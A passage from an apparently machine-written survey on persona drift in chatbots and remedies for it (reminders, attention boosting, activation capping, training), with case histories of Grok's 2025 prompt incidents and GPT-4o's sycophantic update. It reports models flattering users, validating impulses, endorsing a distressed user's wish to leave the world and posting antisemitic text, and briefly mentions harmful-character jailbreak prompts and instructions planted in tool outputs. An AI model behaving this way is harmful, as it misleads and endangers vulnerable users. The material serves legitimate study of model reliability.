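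Other case studies show slower changes. Qwen hedged carefully at the start of a discussion of AI consciousness, but the user kept objecting, and the model eventually wrote "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Llama was cautious at first with a simulated user in distress and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The long conversation history may have caused these changes, but the users' messages also became more intense, so each reply could have been a response to a stronger message.

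Earlier context has some effect of its own on a model's answers, beyond that of the latest message. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the latest message the same. In both *ContextEcho* and the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models answered identical questions differently depending on what came before.

### A pull towards a stable state

Attention decay and accumulated evidence both suggest that a persona could keep changing for as long as a conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They measure it by comparing two models on the same conversation. If q is the tested model's distribution over possible next tokens at turn t and p is GPT-4.1's, the divergence is

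$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Dongre and colleagues then describe how it changes from turn to turn:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t$$

Here g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is random noise and δ is the effect of any reminder. The equilibrium, D*, is the level at which the average change is zero. They estimate it by fitting a straight line to the changes:

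$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise},\qquad D^{*}=-\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative b means that a high divergence tends to fall and a low one to rise. These are the fitted values from a task in which the models rewrote a passage over eight turns:

| Model | Reminders | a | b | D* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1.735 | −0.957 | 1.81 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.742 | −1.250 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
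| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 15.507 | −1.049 | 14.79 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 15.818 | −1.007 | 15.71 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 29.202 | −1.432 | 20.39 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 42.927 | −2.444 | 17.57 | 0.54 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama without reminders, the line predicts that a divergence of 25 will fall by about 6.6 and a divergence of 15 will rise by about 7.7. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force.

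Pure noise would give much the same result. If the divergence at each turn were a random number around a fixed average, independent of the turn before, an unusually high value would probably be followed by a lower one, because most values are lower. A line fitted to the changes would then have a slope of about −1 and an R² of about 0.5, and D* would equal the average. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and two of those have an R² of 0.49. Each fit also uses only seven changes, from eight turns. In a series that short, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, tends to produce a negative slope.

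The mathematics has problems too. A slope of −2.444 means that each deviation from the equilibrium returns 1.444 times as large on the other side, so a model that starts 1 above the equilibrium would be 1.4 below it after one turn, 2.1 above after two and 3.0 below after three. That equilibrium is unstable. Dongre and colleagues also state a limit on how far the divergence can be from D*:

$$|D_t-D^{*}|\le\lambda^{t}\,|D_0-D^{*}|+\frac{\varepsilon-\bar\delta}{1-\lambda}$$

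where λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term shrinks towards zero over time. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative, and the formula eventually requires a distance to be less than zero. With λ at 0.5, ε at 1 and δ̄ at 2, for example, the limit approaches −2. The mistake seems to be that D* stays fixed in the formula when reminders are supposed to move it.

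The divergence may also measure things other than drift. Llama differs from GPT-4.1 from the first turn because it is a different model, so much of D* may have nothing to do with drift. In the rewriting task, the user kept asking for things that conflicted with the original instructions, such as a more conversational tone, so a model that became more conversational was doing what the user had asked.

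Dongre and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to prompted personas. Three models played customers with fixed goals and character traits in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Their average divergence from GPT-4.1 was between 5.8 and 6.9 and stayed within a fairly narrow range throughout. This is evidence against runaway drift over about ten turns, but it doesn't show that anything was pulling the models back.

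### Where conversations settle

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* looks for stable states by comparing the text of the replies. Pairs of models, some of them two copies of the same model, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers turned each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach. Debates between copies began in much the same place and moved apart, and each model tended to end in its own region. When the researchers repeated some debates with new random seeds, they ended in similar regions. The models also ended in separate regions when a neutral role replaced the assigned sides.

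The paper's score for showing that these regions are separate is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and the researchers treat any value above 1 as separation. But that average already includes the spread of both models' endpoints, so the score is always at least 1. Two regions of equal size that completely overlapped would score 2, and five of the eight models scored below 2.1. The repeated runs and the differences in manner are better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself about three times as much as the next model.

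When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each had debated itself. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way to the partner's usual endpoint), Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Random variation in the endpoints can make these figures positive even without any influence, so the exact values are uncertain. But the partners' behaviour changed too, as models that debated Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation.

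A conversation can settle into a state far from the default assistant. The paper cites Anthropic's report that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, moved in more than 90 per cent of conversations from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. One suggested cause is that each copy slightly exaggerated the other's tone. A human user is less likely to do this, although one who shares the model's enthusiasm might.

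### Which explanation fits which drift?

Attention decay and accumulated evidence can both explain why a prompted persona returns to the default, and the experiments support a role for both. Attention decay can explain why the finer details of a character fade even when the conversation is about that character. Accumulated evidence from the conversation's content explains why the persona fades faster during ordinary tasks, and a user's request for practical help may bring out the default at once. Neither explains why Gemini's sarcasm barely faded, which may be due to training.

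Attention decay can't explain a shift in the default persona when there is no persona text for the model to stop attending to. Length alone doesn't explain it either, because *ContextEcho* found the shift in comparison with filler of the same length. For some models the shift appeared within the first few steps, which is too early for a slow build-up. The evidence best fits a quick response to the kind of text in the context, in which the latest message counts heavily and more text of the same kind adds little. This is compatible with the Bayesian account if the first clues count most, and it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the subject of a conversation largely determines where the model's persona ends up. The idea of a stable state describes the levelling off that follows but doesn't yet explain it.

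An operator can test which cause matters more in its own product. Larkfield could take a long conversation in which the assistant has become chatty, rewrite the assistant's earlier replies in formal English at the same length, and ask the same invoice question again. If the new answer is formal, the chatty replies in the history were keeping the drift going. If it is still chatty, the system prompt has probably lost influence, or the customer's messages are setting the tone. Rewriting the customer's messages in formal English as well would help distinguish between the two.

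## Which remedies keep a persona in place, and what do they cost?

An operator that controls only the text a model reads has three ways to slow the fading of a prompted persona. It can resend the whole persona text during the conversation (re-injection), send a short reminder, or correct the particular behaviour that has slipped. Anyone with access to the model itself can also change its calculations or train it further, though some of these methods protect the model's default persona rather than a prompted one.

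### Re-injection, reminders and corrections

Re-injecting the persona text restored the agent Paul in every test, but Paul's harness had lost that text. It's less clear whether repeating the text helps when the original is still in the context. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3, without seeing the persona text. A falling total means the persona is fading.

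There were six conditions, with 200 conversations in each. One had no intervention. In two others, software inserted either the full persona or a two-sentence reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. Another two used the same texts, but inserted them only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its level after turn 4. In the last condition, the same change in score triggered a monitor, a separate model that read the persona, the latest messages and the score for each symptom, then wrote a correction of two to four sentences. Each inserted text stayed in the context only for the next reply.

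| Text inserted | When | Score after turn 4 | Score after turn 28 | Cut in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Complete persona | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona | On detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | On detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction | On detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

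The percentages in the last column cover only the decline after turn 8, when the inserted texts could start to work. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 19.9 points without intervention and by 7.7 with specific corrections, or 61 per cent less. The persona had already lost about a quarter of its score by turn 8, so operators should start inserting text early.

Inserting persona text only when a detector found drift had no overall advantage over inserting it on a fixed schedule. A detector can respond only after the persona has slipped, and this one also intervened more often, typically inserting the complete persona four times and the short reminder five times, compared with three times on the schedule.

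The effect of each insertion seems to wear off quickly. With scheduled re-injection, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when the software had just inserted the persona, and fell by an average of 5.2 points when it hadn't. The steep early decline accounts for part of that difference. Sending the persona five times instead of three helped only slightly.

Re-injection worked better than the short reminder when Leins and colleagues pooled all the conversations, but the difference was not reliable for either version of the persona alone. The reminder had no reliable effect on the version with moderate symptoms, so a restrained persona such as Larkfield's may need the full text.

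The 87 per cent figure warrants more caution than the others. The monitor received scores for the same 18 symptoms that defined success, so it could request exactly what the judges would count next, whether or not this made the student more convincing. It also steered the student back to its behaviour after four turns rather than to the persona text, so it would have preserved a poor start. Leins and colleagues didn't test specific corrections on a fixed schedule or measure how natural the conversations sounded.

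Larkfield could use specific corrections without a monitor model, because a few lines of code can count sentences and find exclamation marks. After a chatty reply, its software might add: "Your last reply was five sentences long. Use at most three, and start with the answer." To test whether this improved the persona as a whole, Larkfield would have to score something the correction doesn't mention, such as how formal human readers find the replies.

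### How well do models recover from a lapse?

Two other experiments support the use of reminders. Dongre and colleagues restated the goals of their simulated customers at turns 4 and 7. Divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the model. A judge model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals and traits rose by 16 to 27 per cent, in one case from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5. The paper also reports falls in divergence of 16 to 42 per cent on a different scale that it doesn't explain. Reminders didn't help on every measure, since the larger Llama model's estimated equilibrium in the rewriting task was slightly higher with them.

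Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, studied recovery after a single lapse. A user's first message gave an instruction such as "Respond using bullet points", and the assistant's replies followed it. Five turns before the test question, the researchers inserted a reply that broke the instruction. They then applied one of several remedies whenever the model broke it again:

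- They repeated the instruction, at a cost of about 30 tokens.
- They explained the mistake and repeated the instruction (50 tokens).
- They had a model rewrite the faulty reply in the history.
- They explained the mistake, showed a corrected reply and repeated the instruction (80 tokens).
- They had a model replace the conversation with a summary and added the instruction.

These are the shares of replies that followed instructions on style after 50 turns:

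| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 1.5% |
| Repeat the instruction | 60.0% | 87.7% |
| Explain and repeat | 60.8% | 88.5% |
| Rewrite the faulty reply | 60.8% | 20.8% |
| Explain, correct and repeat | 51.5% | 86.2% |
| Summarize and repeat | 40.8% | 91.5% |

After 10 turns, the larger model recovered without any remedy and followed the instruction 84 per cent of the time. After 50 turns it almost never followed the instruction unaided, but repeating the instruction restored most of its compliance.

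Rewriting the history to remove the faulty reply worked as well as any other remedy for the smaller model but did little for the larger one. This suggests that the faulty reply was not the only cause of the larger model's drift, and that the model also needed the instruction nearby. In a separate test, the smaller models followed an instruction they had never been given when all the earlier replies followed it. An operator probably needs both a history free of faulty replies and a recent instruction.

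A correction can also do harm by repeating what it forbids. Many of the instructions on security and values banned particular words. In 10-turn conversations, the smaller model's compliance with these instructions fell from 61 to 44 per cent when the correction explained the mistake, showed a rewritten reply and repeated the instruction. Robinette and colleagues attribute this to the banned words appearing repeatedly in the context. Larkfield should therefore avoid quoting a forbidden greeting in its reminders. The study used older open models without system prompts, so the figures may not apply to a current commercial assistant.

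### Reminders that providers insert

Anthropic uses its long-conversation reminder to help Claude keep to its instructions. Because Anthropic writes the reminder, it supports the conduct Anthropic wants, which may differ from a persona a user has built up over a long chat.

Some users blame the reminder for a change in Claude's persona. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that it turns Claude from a collaborative partner into a hostile critic, and objects to users being able to see this happen. By contrast, Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* says users never see the text, which the system appends after the conversation reaches a certain length or a classifier flags something. It also reports that many users started getting these reminders again in 2026. The post is written in the voice of a chatbot companion, so it is weak evidence of how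 Anthropic's software works. Neither source measures how often the reminder changes Claude's manner. When it does, the change isn't drift in the strict sense, because the provider asked for it, but a user who can't see the text can't tell the difference.

Users have also blamed the reminder for Claude's habit of telling them to go to sleep, which may have another cause. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, seems to fully understand why Claude does this. Noqta (2026) traces it to a section on wellbeing in the system prompt, which it believes the reminder repeats after a certain number of tokens. But one of Noqta's examples followed a brief afternoon coding session, which a reminder triggered by length wouldn't explain. Noqta also quotes Sam McAllister of Anthropic, who called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic"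 and hoped to fix it in future models. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause because Anthropic adds blocks of text that its published prompt leaves out, as the developer Simon Willison noted in September 2026.

### Increasing the prompt's influence inside the model

People who run a model themselves can strengthen the effect of the persona text without repeating it. Li and colleagues compared two such methods with repetition on LLaMA-2 70B. For repetition, they inserted the system prompt before each user message with a fixed probability. One of the two methods, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice for every token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Dong and colleagues used almost the same method to make a model play a weak student, but their second run had a default prompt instead of no prompt.

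Li and colleagues' own method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's combined share of attention from π to π^k. Each token's share α_i becomes

$$\alpha_i'=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^{k}}{\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for tokens in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi^{k}}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_i & \text{for all other tokens}\end{cases}$$

where k is between 0 and 1, and a smaller k makes the change stronger. Suppose the prompt's share has fallen to 0.04 and k is 0.5. The new share is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. Each prompt token gets five times as much attention as before, and every other token about 17 per cent less. The shares still add up to 1.

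That extra attention leaves less for other text, including the question the user has just asked. To measure the effect on accuracy, Li and colleagues put questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, into the middle of the conversations. All three methods lowered the scores, and stronger settings lowered them more. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the persona at least as stable as the other two. Guidance worked very well in the first round but much less well later. The comparison used only five personas, arranged in 20 pairs.

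Later methods raise the prompt's share in other ways. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a constant to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before softmax turns them into shares. In tests on 15 tasks, this matched or outperformed prompting and earlier kinds of steering. The paper also warns that too large a boost can suppress parts of the conversation that the model needs. Robinette and colleagues instead calculate attention to the instruction and to the rest of the context separately, then mix the two results in a fixed proportion:

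$$a=0.6\,a_{\text{instruction}}+0.4\,a_{\text{context}}$$

These rules behave differently as a conversation grows. The following shares come from the formulas, with the constant set at 1.79 so that it agrees with split-softmax at 0.04:

| Prompt's original share | Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | Constant added to scores | Fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
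| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Split-softmax compensates more as the prompt's share of attention shrinks, while the fixed mixture does not depend on the original share. The method in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) also adjusts the share while the model runs, for whichever parts of the prompt a user marks as important. The strength of the boost may matter more than how it varies, since Xiang found that a boost that grew with the conversation worked no better than a constant one of the same average size.

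The effect of the fixed mixture varied by model. Averaged over all instructions and conversation lengths, it raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 46 to 83 per cent, the best result of any remedy in the study. But it lowered Gemma 7B's from 57 to 41 per cent, mainly because the model produced more non-answers. An operator would have to retest such a method after every change of model.

### Capping the default persona

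More attention to the system prompt can't help a default persona that has no prompt. Lu and colleagues protect it with activation capping, which stops the model's internal state from moving too far from the default along the Assistant Axis. In each chosen layer, the method updates the activation h as follows:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h,v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the method adds 2v to raise the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Ordinary activation steering would shift the position by the same amount in both cases.

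To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected the positions of 912,000 replies, some from the default persona and some from assigned roles. They set τ at the 25th percentile of these positions, which is close to the default persona's average. At every token, they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts that assigned a harmful character and then made a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still have worked with capping. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence barely changed, and a few improved slightly. But the researchers chose the layers and the limit using results on these same tests, so the trade-off may be less favourable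 on new ones. They also describe using the method in a live product as an open problem.

Capping along this axis weakens a prompted persona that is far from the default. When capped, Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker but steered the user's requests towards legal alternatives or refused them. A pirate persona would probably lose some of its character, while Larkfield's assistant, which is presumably close to the default, might hardly change.

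### Training for consistency

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" after a few turns of advice, even when the researchers reminded the model of its role before every reply. They trained models to simulate patients, students and conversation partners, rewarding them for staying in character over a whole conversation.

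Another model judged whether each line was consistent with the persona prompt, giving it 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The consistency of a conversation with T lines is the average:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

where P is the persona prompt, r_t is the line at turn t and J is the judgement. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to earn higher scores. Consistency rose by 58.5 per cent for the conversation partners, 37.6 per cent for the patients and 20.6 per cent for the students, who had been the most consistent to begin with. The method beat fine-tuning on example conversations, and the improvement lasted in conversations of up to 60 turns.

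The score used to reward the model was also the main measure of success, the same weakness as in the experiment with specific corrections. Human ratings supported the result but covered only ten conversations, and two raters agreed on consistency only about 73 per cent of the time.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified shifts in tone. A simulated patient who never feels better, whatever the therapist does, would get a perfect score for consistency but be of little use for training therapists.

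### What the remedies cost

The number of tokens re-injection adds depends mostly on whether old copies stay in the history. In the earlier example, a 500-token persona text and forty exchanges of 300 tokens add up to 254,000 tokens of input. If the application sends the persona again with every fourth message and removes each copy after one reply, it adds 5,000 tokens, or 2 per cent. If the copies stay, the model processes them again with every later message, so re-injection adds 95,000 tokens, or 37 per cent. Placing the text near the end of the context preserves the savings from prompt caching.

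Monitoring a persona can take far more work than correcting it. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, the judges filled in 28 questionnaires per conversation, two for every reply by the simulated student. Using rules that code can check avoids this work.

| Remedy | Access needed | Running cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-injection | Text only | The persona text each time | Effect wears off between copies |
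| Short reminder | Text only | About 30 tokens each time | Too weak for a subtle persona |
| Specific correction | Text only | A short text plus monitoring | Replies fit the measure, not the persona |
| Classifier-free guidance | Token probabilities | Two runs of the model per token | Less accurate answers |
| Split-softmax | Attention calculations | Little extra computing | Less accurate answers |
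| Activation capping | Activations | Little extra computing | Weakens unusual personas |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | None after training | Punishes reasonable changes |

The least studied drawback is a loss of naturalness. Leins and colleagues found that the persona recovered after an insertion and then slipped again, so a customer could get one formal reply followed by three chatty ones. Some customers might find that stranger than a steady drift towards friendliness.

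None of these experiments with reminders tested the effect on safety either. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models refused more harmful requests as their personas faded, so a remedy that preserves a persona could also keep the model complying with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

### When the persona should give way

Sometimes the chatbot should change its manner. If Larkfield lets customers choose a simpler style and one of them does, re-injecting the original prompt would contradict that choice, so the application should first add the customer's preference to the prompt.

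A more serious case is a customer who starts with a question about an overdue invoice and then writes that the business is failing and they can't go on. A reply of three formal sentences and a link to the billing form would follow the system prompt but ignore the customer's distress. A monitor that scored only tone would make this worse, because it would flag a sympathetic reply as a lapse and insert a correction. Larkfield should write an exception for distress into the persona text, and its software should stop sending tone reminders when a customer's message shows signs of distress.

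A companion persona may need to change in the opposite direction, from warmth towards the more measured default. In one case study by Lu and colleagues, an increasingly isolated user confided in Qwen, which had no persona prompt. Qwen drifted into promising to be with the user forever. With capping, it still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. In a similar conversation, Llama recognized signs of serious distress that it had missed without capping. Lu and colleagues don't claim these were the best possible replies. But if an operator had asked for a devoted companion in the system prompt, sending that prompt again at such a moment could have strengthened the behaviour that put the user at risk.

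## What happened when companies changed the prompt or the model behind a chatbot?

A company can change a chatbot's persona for every user at once by editing the text it injects or by replacing the model. Both kinds of change went wrong publicly in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed altered instructions for two episodes with its chatbot Grok, and OpenAI blamed training for a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. But at both companies, the injected text and the model probably both contributed.

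### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to posts about something else. In a statement on 16 May, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt made early on 14 May (The Decoder, 2025). The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement as quoted by IT-Online. xAI did not quote the instruction itself. Grok's replies to users included a supposed quotation of it, but models can generate false quotations.

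Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists xAI's planned remedies. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It would also add checks on prompt edits, because whoever made the unauthorized change had got around the existing review. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

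The public could see part of the next change because xAI had published Grok's prompt on GitHub. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Anyone reading the prompt would naturally have blamed the new line.

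xAI blamed something else. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI listed the lines it held responsible. They described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply as a human would. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published a new prompt.

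An instruction to reflect a post's tone lets whoever writes the post control the persona. Musk's explanation on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", fits this. But on 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reports. Both explanations could be true, since a prompt can produce a hateful voice only if the model can write that way and doesn't refuse. They imply different fixes, though. If the old lines were the whole problem, deleting them would solve it, whereas Musk expected the solution to come from a new base model. Running the old instructions on another model would help show how much the prompt and the model each contributed.

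Publishing prompts lets outsiders check when a line changed and what it said, which they couldn't do in May. But it doesn't show them everything the software adds to the context, and the harmful text in July came from those additions. Grok has also remained sensitive to the text it reads since these incidents. In 2026 tests by McCauley and colleagues, Grok 4.20 followed nearly half of the format instructions planted in tool outputs.

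### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, but kept the same name. The update that caused trouble reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

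OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the damage. OpenAI didn't consider the edit sufficient, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says it had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it relied too much on short-term feedback.

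The tests before launch missed the problem for related reasons. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and followed the users' ratings. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so such a trial can make sycophancy look like an improvement. OpenAI now promises to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the other measurements look good.

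Users also had little warning. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* opens with improvements to memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics. OpenAI later admitted it should have given more detail about the changes.

The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) obtained leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the correction. The launch version included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", much like the old Grok instruction to reflect a post's tone. In its longer account, OpenAI says little about this line and concentrates on the rewards.

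Separating the two causes would take four tests, with each model running under each prompt. Suppose these were the shares of replies that contained flattery (the numbers are invented):

| | Earlier prompt | Launch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 10% | 15% |
| Updated model | 30% | 50% |

Flattery has risen by 40 points. Changing only the model adds 20 points and changing only the prompt adds 5, which leaves 15 points that appear only when both change:

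$$50-30-15+10=15$$

In this example, correcting the prompt on Sunday would cut flattery from 50 to 30 per cent, and removing the remaining 20 points would require the rollback. That matches the order of events, but OpenAI's two accounts contain no such comparison, so the real proportions are unknown.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, and many users objected because the new model was less warm. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but brought it back for paying subscribers after the protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The technology site 9to5Mac notes that Apple made the same switch with iOS 26, so people who used ChatGPT through Siri also got the new model.

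Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged complaints that GPT-5 felt "colder" and said the company had already made its tone warmer, according to a CNBC report cited by Asianet Newsable. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 brought a warmer default and more presets. ChatGPT already offered Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky as additions. In April, after the flattery episode, OpenAI had said users would be able to choose from several default personalities, explaining that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

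A preset can instruct a new model to be warm, but it can't reproduce the old model's particular warmth. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026: the improved controls, and the fact that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, since free users couldn't choose it. Even 0.1 per cent of 500 million people would be 500,000. OpenAI says business customers kept GPT-4o inside their Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions, until 3 April.

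OpenAI has retired later models more quickly. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after launch, and automatically continued existing conversations on newer models. A user could therefore return to an old chat and get the next reply from a different model, which would read the previous model's replies as its own.

Tone also changed between these replacements. Most of the changes below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*:

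| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI updated | Intended change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | System prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone better suited to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
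| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More direct, with less formatting and less empty agreement |

Only the January entry lists a change to the system prompt. The source for the August update is the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026). According to 9to5Mac, the update applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats but not in ChatGPT Work and Codex, so for a time two models with different styles shared that name.

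GPT-6 reached ordinary chats on 7 October. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, most paying customers get GPT-6 Sol, and people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-6 Luna. By late November, OpenAI was introducing GPT-6.2 and had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the older model called the replacement inferior and the change "painful". Complaints like these show that some users notice and dislike a change of manner, but not how many prefer the new one, because satisfied users have less reason to post.

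### Why a persona prompt doesn't carry over unchanged

When a provider replaces the model, the same persona text can produce a different persona, mainly because the new model behaves differently by default. Operators write persona text to correct the current model's defaults. Larkfield's ban on greetings and emoji, for example, suits a cheerful model but could make a more reserved one curt.

The Bayesian account allows a rough calculation. In the earlier example, the formal character had a prior probability of 0.1, and Larkfield's prompt was 99 times more likely in a text where that character speaks. If only the prior changes, the results are:

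| Formal character's prior | Its probability with the prompt | Chance of opening with "Hi!" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (a chattier new model) | 67% | 21% |
| 0.10 (the old model) | 92% | 6% |
| 0.30 (a more formal new model) | 98% | 2% |

A new model may also follow instructions more or less literally than its predecessor. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o at following precise instructions, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) made a similar claim comparing that model with GPT-5. Following instructions more closely can expose a badly written prompt. Larkfield asks for at most three sentences, and an old model might have written a fourth when a customer needed one more step, whereas a stricter model would leave that step out.

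The provider's own prompt affects personas set up in a consumer app. From 22 January 2026, ChatGPT users' existing custom instructions were combined with a new system prompt. Larkfield avoids this problem because it calls the model through the API.

Some techniques stop working when the model changes. On some newer Claude models, for example, operators can no longer write the start of the reply or change the temperature. An operator that relied on either to keep a character steady has to find a substitute, whatever the new model's default behavior.

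*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts. The share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version often put extra formatting marks around its code, so part of the drop came from a change in presentation rather than a loss of skill. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the steps when prompted to.

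That study was about tasks, and the models it used are now outdated. Newer comparisons also show that the same text can affect related models very differently. For example, in tests by Dong and colleagues, one Qwen 2.5 model refused plain off-topic questions twice as often as a larger one given the same role prompts, and *ContextEcho* found wide differences between Claude models in how far their default manner shifts. Neither experiment followed one persona prompt through successive releases of a commercial model, so an operator can't use them to predict how its own prompt will fare.

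### Pinned versions and their retirement dates

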